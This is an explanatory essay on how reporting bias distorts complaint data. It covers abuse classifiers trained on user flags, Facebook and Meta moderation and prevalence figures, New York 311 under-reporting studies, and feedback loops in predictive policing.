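chance of a report = c × chance that the post is abusive

A classifier trained on user reports will score posts too low but rank them correctly, and dividing each score by c, the share of abuse that users report, will correct the scores. For example, if users reported a quarter of all abuse, a post that was certainly abusive would score 0.25, and dividing by 0.25 would give 1.

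This assumption fails when reporting rates differ between groups. Users in the example reported 37.5% of the abuse overall. Dividing by 0.375 gives abusive posts aimed at the first group a corrected score of 1.33, which is impossible for a probability, and those aimed at the second group 0.67. The correction also leaves posts in the wrong order. Before correction, a post aimed at the first group with only a 60% chance of being abusive scores 0.30, while a certainly abusive post aimed at the second group scores 0.25, and dividing both by 0.375 keeps the first one higher.

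If the company knew both reporting rates, it could divide the first group's scores by 0.5 and the second's by 0.25, and all the abusive posts would score 1. *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification* (2023) shows how to recover such rates using an unbiased sample. Without one, developers need further assumptions. However, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis found in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) that allowing for selective labelling improved classifiers even when the researchers didn't know how the selection worked.

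Partial knowledge of reporting rates can also help. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes testing whether a group's share of reports exceeds its expected share by more than a chosen factor. If a group files four times as many reports per member as everyone else, and its members are at most twice as likely to report an incident, they must be experiencing at least twice as many incidents per member.

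The example also assumes that the classifier can distinguish posts by the group they target. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested how much this matters for models that detect disease in images. In its experiments, 25% of one group's positive cases were relabelled as negative in the training data, and the models were then tested against correct labels. When the models could not easily distinguish the groups, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the models learned what the disease looked like from the correctly labelled group. As the groups became easier to distinguish, the models performed worse on the mislabelled group.

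In the invented example, a classifier that couldn't tell which group a post targeted would score every abusive post at 0.375 and treat the two groups alike. With a cut-off of 0.4, it would miss all the abuse, which the company would probably notice. But abusive posts often name or describe their targets, so a text classifier can often learn which group a post targets.

### Do users report abuse of their own side more?

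Enock, Margetts and Bright (2026), in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, ran five preregistered experiments in the United States. Each had between 310 and 320 participants, split about equally between two sides of a public dispute. Participants read a short news story followed by 24 abusive comments, 24 mildly critical ones and a few neutral ones. The researchers asked them to click the flag icon next to any comment they found offensive and would normally want to report.

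The researchers adapted the abusive comments from real ones, including calls for violence and descriptions of people as vermin. In the first four experiments, each participant saw comments about only one side, and the wording was the same for both sides except for the target. The fifth mixed comments about both sides in one feed.

| Dispute | Abuse of own side flagged | Abuse of other side flagged | Increase in rate | Increase in odds |
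|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 50.5% | 43.8% | 15% | 31% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 12% | 27% |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 16% | 37% |
| Abortion | 65.4% | 53.7% | 22% | 63% |
| Abortion, mixed feed | 60.4% | 56.6% | 7% | 17% |

Participants clearly distinguished abuse from criticism, flagging between 47% and 60% of the abuse but only 1% to 4% of the criticism. Whether a comment was abuse or criticism affected their flagging far more than whose side it attacked.

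According to the paper's abstract, participants were "between 17% and 63% more likely" to flag abuse of their own side. Those figures match the increases in the odds of a flag, which are larger than the increases in the flagging rate. In the first abortion experiment, participants flagged 65.4% of the abuse of their own side and 53.7% of the abuse of the other side. The odds of a flag were 1.89 (65.4 flagged for every 34.6 left) for their own side and 1.16 for the other. The odds were therefore 63% higher for their own side, but the rate was 22% higher, and most readers would take "more likely" to refer to the rate. Across the five experiments, the flagging rate was 7% to 22% higher for abuse of the participants' own side.

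Not every group showed the bias. Democrats flagged 46.1% of the abuse aimed at Democrats and 45.6% of the abuse aimed at Republicans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Republicans flagged 54.9% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 41.8% of the abuse aimed at Democrats. Two of the 24 abusive comments in the published list call the target "lefties", which probably seemed out of place when the target was Republicans. Enock and colleagues found no consistent difference between left and right across the other disputes. In the mixed feed, for example, supporters of abortion rights flagged abuse more often when it targeted their own side, while opponents showed the bias only when flagging criticism.

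To estimate how far this bias could distort a complaint log, suppose four in five users of a site belong to one side of the abortion dispute, and everyone flags at the rates in the first abortion experiment, where the bias was strongest. An average reader would then flag abuse of the larger side 63% of the time and abuse of the smaller side 56% of the time. A classifier with a cut-off of 0.6 would treat the two differently, but this 7-point gap is much narrower than the 25-point gap in the earlier example, where the rates were 50% and 25%. A gap that wide would need other causes, such as differences in who sees the posts.

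Even the low flagging rate for criticism could matter, because ordinary disagreement is probably much more common than abuse. At the rates in the Democrat–Republican experiment, half of all flags would be on mild criticism if it were 36 times as common as abuse. People were also more likely to flag criticism of their own side. In the climate experiment, they flagged 4.6% of it, compared with 0.5% of criticism of the other side. Unless reviewers reject these flags, a classifier trained on the resulting labels will learn to treat criticism of some groups as abuse.

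A mock feed can't show how often people report abuse in ordinary life. Participants were told to look for offensive comments and were paid about £9 an hour, but still left roughly half of some very severe abuse unflagged. The feed had no usernames, profile pictures or counts of likes, and nobody was scrolling in a hurry. The sample wasn't nationally representative, and Enock and colleagues did not measure how strongly people identified with their side. The experiments are better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is on any real platform.

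### When people report together

So far the formula has assumed that every report concerns a real incident. Some reports concern acceptable content, so a more complete version is

reports = real incidents × reporting rate + false reports

Zhang and colleagues cite a study of the Chinese network Weibo in which celebrities' fans publicly coordinated reports against posts that criticised their idols. One interviewee said that hateful people had worked together to falsely report some of her friends and colleagues for spam or other offences, and that the platform then suspended their accounts. Another study they cite found that video game players reported teammates they blamed for losing.

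Organised reporting can also target harmful content. Taylor Swift's fans, for example, worked together to report fake pornographic images of her on X. Most interviewees who had been asked to flag a post said they looked at it and decided for themselves, but one admitted he might flag a post without checking it.

This makes the number of reports on a post hard to interpret. Fifty reports could come from fifty people who independently found it offensive or from members of a single group chat. A company that ranks posts by how many reports they receive will respond faster to well-organised groups, whether or not they are right. False reports also undermine the usual methods for learning from positive and unlabelled data, which assume that every labelled example is positive. Having reviewers check each report removes many false ones, but it can't recover abuse that nobody reported.

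### How accurate are the reports?

An older study suggests that most users report honestly. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2015) examined 10 million abuse reports from 2012 and 2013 on Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site that has since closed. Human inspectors checked each report before deleting anything. Users could file as many reports as they liked and faced no penalty for false ones, so the reporting system was easy to misuse.

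The number of flags a user filed correlated strongly with the number that inspectors upheld (0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers). For flags a user received, the correlations with upheld flags were 0.90 and 0.87. Kayes and colleagues conclude that a reported post very probably broke the rules. But a correlation doesn't show what share of reports were valid, since it would be 1 even if inspectors had upheld exactly half of each user's flags. The figures do make it unlikely that a large group of heavy reporters filed mostly false complaints.

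Even valid flags were a poor guide to which users the site should suspend. People who posted more questions also received more upheld flags, and only about half of the most-flagged 1% of users lost their accounts. About 40% of the users whom the site did suspend had never received a flag, so moderators must have found their offences in some other way.

Reports can therefore be accurate and still leave out much of the harmful content. In the invented example, all 750 reports were correct, but the classifier trained on them missed every abusive post aimed at the second group.

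## What did Facebook's classifiers and user reports each miss?

Software that looks for abuse without waiting for a report also misses some of it. In 2019 a large team at Facebook (now Meta) finished a two-year project called "worst of the worst", which compared what the company's hate speech software removed with what users found most harmful. The Washington Post obtained internal documents about the project.

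### What users found most harmful

In an online survey, the researchers asked more than 10,000 Facebook users to rate how harmful 75 hateful posts from the site were. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers expected executives to worry about conservative opinion, so they also visited white conservatives in Southern states, who gave similar answers.

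According to a document from April 2020, roughly 90% of Facebook's hate speech takedowns were statements of contempt, inferiority or disgust about white people and men, though the period this covers is unclear. But in 2019, 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful targeted Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people.

One percentage is a share of takedowns and the other is a share of only the reports that users considered most serious, so they aren't directly comparable. But if 90% of takedowns concerned white people and men, only about 10% can have concerned everyone else.

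User reports alone would be weak evidence of a fault in the software, because people choose what to report and flag abuse aimed at their own side slightly more often. The survey avoided this problem because the researchers chose which posts people rated. It couldn't show how common each kind of post was, but the same kinds were worst in both the survey and the reports.

### Why the software missed the worst posts

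The researchers found several causes. Facebook's rules were "race-blind", meaning they treated an insult the same way whoever it targeted. The software concentrated on common, milder insults such as "men are pigs" rather than on rarer, more harmful posts. It also couldn't easily tell hostile uses of a slur from friendly ones within a community, so Facebook didn't let it delete many slurs automatically. That decision protected people who had reclaimed a slur, but it left hostile uses online until somebody reported them.

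Suppose a site has 9,000 mild insults about men and 1,000 severely racist posts, and its software removes 80% of the insults and 30% of the racist posts. It removes 7,500 of the 10,000 posts, or 75%, and 96% of the removed posts are insults about men. If users consider each racist post ten times as harmful as each insult, the software has removed only 54% of the harm.

Facebook's public figures didn't show what its classifiers and user reports each missed. In 2019 the company said that its software caught more than 80% of hate speech before anyone reported it. This "proactive rate" is a share of the content Facebook removes, so it leaves out everything the company misses. The rate rose from 23.6% when Facebook first published it to over 97% by 2021, when the company acknowledged that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" (Facebook, 2021).

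Facebook's own researchers estimated that the company acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech, according to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*. That estimate could be right even if the proactive rate, the share of removed items that software found before users reported them, is high. If users post a million hateful items and the company removes 40,000, of which its software found 38,800 first, the proactive rate is 97%, but the company has removed only 4% of the hate speech.

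### What executives accepted

In December 2019 the researchers proposed that the software automatically remove hate speech against only five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. They hoped to add more groups after retraining it. Facebook would still delete direct threats of violence against anyone, and moderators would still review whatever users reported.

Joel Kaplan, the head of public policy, and other executives rejected most of the plan in February 2020. They felt it protected too few groups and would expose the company to criticism. For example, it would have ended the automatic deletion of comments against Mexicans and women. A document prepared for Kaplan also mentioned possible objections from "conservative partners". But the executives agreed to stop automatically removing posts about white people, Americans and men.

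That change dealt with only half the problem. In the invented example, it would cut removals from 7,500 to 300 but still leave 700 of the severely racist posts online.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company had adopted parts of the project, and that adopting all of it would have meant fewer automatic removals of claims that women are inferior or expressions of contempt for multiracial people. His point about women fits the proposal, but the one about multiracial people seems to conflict with the Post's account, which lists people of mixed race among the five protected groups.

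In this case the crowd's ratings and complaints exposed a bias in both the classifier and the rules behind it. An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the bias, because "men are pigs" did break the rules, so removing it would have counted as correct. The survey helped because people rated how harmful a post was, which the rules did not consider.

Civil rights groups had been complaining about the same problem for years. Rashad Robinson, who led Color of Change, said that Facebook dismissed their complaints as "isolated incidents" and asked them for data. Facebook had data itself, but it didn't share the project's findings with these groups or with the civil rights auditors it had hired. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, said the company told her it didn't record which groups hate speech targeted.

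### Meta decides to wait for reports

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would rely much more on user reports. Its filters had been scanning for every kind of violation, but would now focus on illegal and severe ones, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. Meta would act on less severe violations only after someone reported them. It would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything.

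Meta wanted to reduce wrongful removals. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Zuckerberg acknowledged the tradeoff, saying "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

Wrongful removals can hurt the groups that hate speech rules are meant to protect. Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, told an Australian royal commission on antisemitism that Jewish users had complained about the removal of posts in which they spoke out against antisemitism. The digital rights group EFF said that relying less on automated flagging should, in theory, reduce censorship, but it condemned Meta for loosening its rules on anti-LGBTQ+ speech at the same time.

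Fortune (2025) reported that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, was more worried about the company's changes to how it handles harmful content than about the end of fact-checking, which Meta announced the same day. Ofcom's finding that most adults don't report the potentially harmful content they see partly supports his worry.

### Fewer removals

Facebook acted on 5.8 million hateful items in the last quarter of 2024. The figure fell to 3.4 million in the next quarter, the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). By the third quarter of 2025 it was 1.2 million, down 79% from the end of 2024.

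Fewer mistaken removals can't explain most of this fall. If two in ten of the 5.8 million removals were wrong, about 4.6 million were right under the old rules, nearly four times the later total. Hate speech removals may have been less accurate than average, but the narrower rules, the stricter filters and waiting for user reports probably account for much of the difference. Meta made these changes together, so the totals don't separate their effects.

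The commission asked Good for a plausible explanation. He said he didn't know and didn't want to speculate, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. He agreed that some content might stay up because nobody reports it, and said Meta was monitoring this "very carefully".

Reports don't help much if the company leaves the reported posts online. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, said in April 2026 that Instagram had left up 93% of the hateful and extremist content the League's researchers reported. The League chose what to report, so Meta's looser rules may have allowed some of those posts.

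Meta also said that its proactive rate, the share of removed content that its systems found before a user reported it, fell in early 2025. The rate measures how Meta found the posts it removed, not how many people saw the rest. Social Media Today reported a 20% drop for bullying and harassment over three quarters and concluded that users were seeing more of such content, but this doesn't follow from the rate alone. The rate stayed high where Meta kept its filters on. For child sexual exploitation, it was above 97% in the first half of 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026).

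### Did Meta's decisions become more accurate?

Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) it put the reduction at more than 75%. Social Media Today objected that a company removing far less content will naturally make fewer mistakes. If 15% of Facebook's hate speech removals had been wrong throughout, the fall from 5.8 million to 1.2 million removals would have cut wrongful removals by 79%, from 870,000 to 180,000, with no improvement in accuracy.

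A fairer measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of about 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026.

Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies that 10% to 20% of removals were wrong, which is a precision of 80% to 90%. If the later figure is comparable, the share of wrong removals then fell to about 8% or 9%. Precision therefore seems to have improved, but by less than the drop in the number of mistakes suggests. Precision also doesn't count harmful posts that Meta leaves up.

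### Checking complaints against a random sample

Removals and complaints both depend on somebody, or some software, noticing a post. Prevalence is the share of all content views that break a rule. As Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains, the company takes a sample of views, meaning occasions when a post appeared on somebody's screen. Reviewers label the content in the sample, and Meta calculates

prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated total views

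Facebook (2019) compared measuring prevalence to testing the air for pollution. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view, whether or not anybody complains about it. Prevalence therefore includes posts that users saw before Meta removed them, posts that reviewers wrongly left up and posts that nobody noticed. If reports of bullying halved while its prevalence stayed the same, Meta would have good reason to think users were reporting less of it.

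Violations are rare, which makes their prevalence hard to measure. With a simple random sample, Meta would need about 1.15 million views to estimate a prevalence of 0.075% to within 0.005 percentage points, and only about 860 of those views would show a violation. For some rules, Meta therefore samples more heavily where violations are more common, such as in groups. Analysts must then give each view from those areas less weight, or the estimate will be too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system in which machine learning guides the sampling and a language model labels the results.

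Meta says prevalence has stayed about the same in most areas since January 2025. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation, replied that the new rules changed what counts as a violation, so the figures may not reflect what is happening on the platforms. If a post insulting immigrants broke the old rules but not the new ones, views of it counted towards prevalence in 2024 but no longer do. People could see more such posts while the prevalence of "hateful conduct" stayed flat. Meta could test this by having reviewers label the same sample under both sets of rules.

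A worldwide average can also hide a sharp rise in one place. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after the change. It found that violent threats had quadrupled and harassment had more than doubled, according to *Watchdog*, an AFP story in The Star. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase in 2025. But Meta handles threats under a separate policy on violence and incitement, so its reply doesn't address the main finding. The comparison also doesn't show that the policy change caused the rise, since political events in those months may have produced more threats.

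An overall average can also hide differences between users. Suppose hateful posts make up 0.02% of most people's views but 0.10% of the views of a minority who account for one view in twenty. The overall prevalence is 0.024%, which rounds to 0.02% and hides the minority's higher exposure. Meta's measurement also leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram.

### Prevalence depends on labellers too

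With a random sample, user complaints don't determine which posts the company examines, but reviewers still have to decide which ones break a rule. Meta says two people may review an item, with a third breaking any tie. This catches individual mistakes, but not those all three reviewers make because Meta's training led them to read a rule too narrowly.

The effect of the reviewers can be written as

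measured prevalence = true prevalence × share of violations caught + share of harmless views × false alarm rate

In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better training for reviewers and changes to their workflows. If the true prevalence was 0.10% all along and there were no false alarms, the reviewers must previously have missed about a third of the violations. But because violations are so rare, starting to label just one harmless view in 3,000 as nudity would also produce almost the whole rise.

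Meta has given a different explanation for nearly every change in the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Quarter | Measured prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
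| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and workflows |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured figure tripled in eighteen months. The R Street Institute, a think tank that supports Meta's approach, said the increases in early 2025 were too marginal to justify reversing that approach, but it was referring to the rise to 0.09%. Meta's explanations suggest that part of the later increase was real and part came from the labelling. To tell how much each contributed, Meta would need its newly trained reviewers to relabel an old sample.

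Meta said in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The report for the first half of 2026 shows the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. If similar models both enforce the rules and measure prevalence, and they overlook the same posts, measured prevalence will be too low. Precision depends on labels too, because Meta calculates it by having people recheck a sample of removals.

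### User notices and trusted flaggers in the EU

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish what happens to notices of allegedly illegal content. Anyone can send a notice, but priority goes to those from "trusted flaggers", which are expert organisations designated by national regulators. Facebook first checks the reported content against its own rules and removes it if it breaks them. If it doesn't, Facebook considers whether the content is illegal and may block it in the country concerned.

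The table uses the counts for January to June 2025 in Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

| Source and subject of notices | Notices | Led to removal or blocking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users: intellectual property | 129,103 | 45,392 | 35% |
| Users: defamation | 189,747 | 30,336 | 16% |
| Users: privacy | 48,135 | 6,793 | 14% |
| Users: other illegal content | 286,903 | 44,040 | 15% |
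| Trusted flaggers: all subjects | 401 | 317 | 79% |

Facebook acted on about 19% of the users' notices overall. The users who sent the other 81% weren't necessarily careless or dishonest, because an ordinary user can't easily judge whether a false statement meets a country's legal definition of defamation. Duplicates also affect the percentage, because Facebook applies its original decision to later notices about the same content. One lawful but unpopular post could therefore account for many rejected notices.

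The trusted flaggers' 79% is probably too high. It leaves out 339 of their notices, none of which led to a removal or restriction, because a technical fault kept Meta from assigning them to either Facebook or Instagram. If all 339 had concerned Facebook, the share would have been 43%, still more than twice the users' rate.

Trusted flaggers may be more accurate, but they sent only 401 notices. Of these, 83 concerned hate speech or hateful conduct, and 64 of those led to removals. Over the same six months, Facebook removed 923,388 items in the EU for hateful conduct on its own initiative, about half of them automatically. Notices from trusted flaggers could give a developer some well-checked examples, but they are far too few to show how common hate speech is. They also depend on what the organisations look for, and 254 of the 401 notices were about fraud and scams.

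The number of user notices may soon change even if the amount of illegal content does not. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users*, reported on 30 November that Meta had made illegal content easier to flag.

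## What do complaint records in public services leave out?

Cities, police forces and child welfare agencies learn about many problems only when somebody reports them. As on a social network, the number of reports depends on how many problems there are and how readily people report them. A neighbourhood with many complaints may have more problems, more people watching for them, or more trust that the authority will respond. Researchers can sometimes tell which explanation applies by using street inspections or surveys about unreported crimes.

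### City hotlines

Many American cities run a 311 service, which residents call or message about potholes, fallen trees and other problems that aren't emergencies. New York's service receives over three million reports a year. The city usually doesn't know about a fallen branch until somebody reports it, and even then it doesn't know when the branch fell. If one district sends half as many reports as another, its trees may be healthier or its residents may be slower to call.

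Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separate these explanations by using duplicate reports. Once one person has reported a branch, the city knows it exists. Any further reports show how quickly people in that area report a problem that is certainly there. For each area and type of problem,

reporting pace = duplicate reports ÷ days from first report to inspection, with both totalled over all problems

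Suppose a district has five fallen branches, and the waits between first report and inspection add up to 50 days. If ten duplicate reports arrive in that time, the pace is 0.2 reports a day per open problem. In a second district, five duplicates in 50 days give a pace of 0.1. The average delay before the first report is 1 divided by the pace, or 5 days in the first district and 10 in the second. If reports arrive independently and at a steady pace, then

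share of problems reported within t days = 1 − e^(−pace × t)

Residents report 86% of problems within ten days in the first district and 63% in the second. If 100 branches fell in each district on the same day, ten days later the city would have reports of 86 in the first district and 63 in the second.

Each district's reporting rate excludes the first report of each problem. The city only has records of problems that were reported at least once, so including first reports would make every district's rate look higher than it is.

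Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees, made between June 2017 and June 2020. They accounted for the condition and risk that inspectors later recorded for each tree. The table shows their estimates of the average delay before somebody reports a problem.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
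| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The delay in Queens is about twice as long in every row because the model applies a single borough effect to all types of problem. This ratio is more reliable than the number of days. To fit the data, the model also assumes that about two thirds of problems never attract duplicates, which the delays in the table do not account for.

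Whiter, richer and better-educated areas reported problems faster. Densely populated areas did too, since more people walk past a damaged tree there, but density didn't explain the other differences. Each association was modest. For example, reporting was 5.8% faster with an increase of one standard deviation in the white share of the population. Areas with more Hispanic residents also reported slightly faster, and the poverty rate had no clear effect.

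Slow reporting accounts for only part of the inequality. In Manhattan, the city typically dealt with the most dangerous trees within 2 days of the problem occurring, compared with within 14 days in Queens. Bronx residents reported such trees quickly, but the city was slow to deal with them, so more complaints would not have fixed the delay.

### Checking complaints against inspections

The duplicate-report method works only for problems that several strangers can notice independently. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) checks complaints more directly by combining 9.6 million New York complaints with about a million inspection results from 2021 to 2023. It excludes inspections that a complaint had probably triggered, since those would only show conditions where somebody had already complained.

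A model trained only on complaints predicted later street inspection results poorly, with a correlation of 0.10. Adding past inspections to the training data raised the correlation to 0.53. But the complaints-only model was better at predicting future complaints, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.24 for the combined model. A city that tested both models on complaint data would therefore choose the one that was worse at predicting inspection results.

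Complaints were still useful for some problems. When inspections were scarce, adding complaints improved predictions about rats, because rat complaints did track what inspectors found.

For the same inspection result, areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents complained more, which agrees with the findings on trees. Other patterns differ between studies. Balachandar and colleagues found more reporting in areas with older residents, whereas Liu and colleagues found faster reporting in areas with younger ones. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) found more flood reporting in areas with more homeowners. Areas with more renters, however, reported tree problems faster.

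This makes it risky to correct one type of complaint using what is known about another. Balachandar and colleagues had inspections for only 5 of their 139 problem types. For the other 134, they assumed people's reporting habits matched the average for those five.

Where a city has no inspections, reports from neighbouring areas can provide some evidence of unreported problems. If residents of every area around a district report flooding after a storm but nobody in the district does, it probably flooded too. Agostini and colleagues built a model on this reasoning and gave it the reports from roughly the first four hours of Hurricane Ida in 2021. It was better than models that ignored under-reporting at predicting which areas would report floods over the following days. However, those later reports came from the same residents, so the test can't confirm that areas with no reports at all had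 flooded.

Neighbours and passers-by can't tell much about whether a flat is cold, so heating complaints come mostly from the people who live there. *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies heating and hot water complaints, which make up more than a third of New York's 311 complaints. Its model uses features of the building, such as the age of its boiler, to estimate the chance of a heating problem. It uses characteristics of the neighbourhood to estimate the chance that a household will call. The number of homes also matters, because one call puts a building on record and a large building is more likely to produce one, just as a widely read post is more likely to be reported.

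This approach depends on the features of a building capturing the real risk. If landlords in poor areas neglect boilers that look fine in the records, the model will underestimate both the number of cold flats there and the number that go unreported.

### Fair treatment of complaints

An agency can treat every complaint equally and still serve neighbourhoods unequally if some report fewer of their problems. In the example of the fallen branches, the city knew about 86 problems in one district and 63 in the other. If it treated half the complaints from each as urgent, it would urgently deal with 43 branches in the first and about 32 in the second. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which proposes an automated system for sorting New York's complaints, acknowledges that its fairness measure has this weakness. The measure compares how many complaints the city escalates with how many it receives, so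 it carries over any difference in reporting unless someone corrects for it first.

The city may find it easier to change its schedule than to change who reports problems. Liu and colleagues suggest giving priority to problems that probably went unreported for a long time, and sending inspectors to areas where people report slowly without waiting for a complaint. New York's parks department was considering both. In a follow-up paper, *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, Liu and Garg (2024) simulated different ways of dividing tree inspectors between the boroughs. Some were both fairer and more efficient than the city's actual practice, and plans based on 2019 data continued to do better in later years. One reason is that long delays in a single borough also worsen the results for the whole city.

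### Crime reports and the wrong hot spots

Police forces use past crime reports to decide where to patrol, sometimes with software that predicts the next day's "hot spots". But people report some offences far more often than others. In a 2018 survey of US crime victims, people had reported 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults.

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulates how differences in crime reporting affect predictions in Bogotá, Colombia. It uses a 2014 survey of about 10,000 residents, which asked whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share of people who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who had reported the crime from 13% to 33%.

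In the district of Usaquén, 18% of people had been victims of crime, and 13% of those victims had reported it. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims, and 28% of them had reported it. That works out to 23 reports per 1,000 residents in Usaquén and 36 in Kennedy. A police database would therefore show more crime per resident in Kennedy, even though a larger share of Usaquén's residents had been victims.

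Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crimes at these rates and deleted the unreported ones. They trained a model similar to PredPol, a widely used commercial system, which assumes that one crime makes others nearby more likely for a while. Each day the model picked 50 hot spots, the square kilometres where it expected the most crime. It gave each district about the right number of hot spots when it learned from all crimes, but when it learned only from reported crimes, it gave Usaquén 20% of the hot spots it should have had and Kennedy 126%. A square kilometre in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, needed 2.7 times as much crime, reported and unreported, as one in Kennedy before the model would pick it.

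Dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but often put them in the wrong places. Dividing by Usaquén's 13% multiplies every prediction there by nearly eight, including the effects of chance. If two streets each had five crimes, and victims happened to report two on the first and none on the second, the correction would make the first look far more dangerous and leave the second at zero. Correcting individual streets would require a separate survey of each small area.

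This simulation shows that patrols can go to the wrong district, but it doesn't show that poorer or minority districts are always worse off. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where the victim and offender were both Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. Other studies they cite found no consistent link between a neighbourhood's poverty and its reporting. Misdirected patrols can leave victims in one district unprotected and subject people in another to more stops.

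Some research on police software does not account for differences in reporting rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), set in Baltimore, assumed the same rate in every neighbourhood and listed this among its limitations.

### Do police officers correct for under-reporting?

Some areas report less of their crime than others, and experienced officers might be expected to know this. In a preliminary draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) tested 182 captains of Colombia's national police, most of whom had recently commanded a station or managed police resources. The captains saw the number of reports from each of two invented neighbourhoods, could look up each neighbourhood's reporting rate, and earned money for correctly choosing the one with more crime.

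For example, 120 reports at a reporting rate of 75% imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at 50% imply 200. The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time when they had to adjust for reporting, as in this example. That is worse than guessing. More than a third chose not to look at the reporting rates, which were free to view.

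Software that made the correction did not help on average. Captains who already adjusted for reporting rates followed its advice, and those who didn't adjust overrode it. The task was artificial, but the results suggest that publishing reporting rates, or building them into a model, won't be enough unless officers accept the correction.

### Why patrols can create a feedback loop

Police record some crimes because residents report them and others because officers discover them on patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed why the two kinds of record have different effects.

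One model of police patrols starts with an urn containing one ball for each past incident, red for area A and black for area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely. The area without a patrol gains no balls that day because nobody discovers crimes there.

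If areas A and B have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on how many balls each area starts with and on luck. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the officer eventually goes only to B.

Residents can call from an area that has no patrol, so their reports keep that area's colour in the urn. The table applies the urn model's formula to two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. On those estimates, the first area should get 57% of patrols. The last row adds a difference in reporting between the areas, which Ensign and colleagues did not include.

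| Incidents in the data | Patrols sent to the first area in the long run |
|---|---|
| Only those that patrols discover | 100% |
| Both kinds, with equal weight | 60% |
| Only residents' reports, with equal reporting rates | 57% |
| Only residents' reports, with people in the first area half as likely to report | 40% |

Adding residents' reports weakens the feedback without removing it. In simulations, PredPol remained prone to runaway loops even with many such reports. Relying only on residents' reports removes the feedback, but unequal reporting then leaves a steady error that more data won't reduce. In the last row, the area with more crime gets fewer patrols.

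Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that patrols discover. If police spend 90% of their time in one of two areas, an analyst would drop 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In simulations with the urn model and a version of PredPol, this brought patrols close to the true crime rates. The method assumes that residents' reports reflect true crime, and Ensign and colleagues concede that it might not work otherwise.

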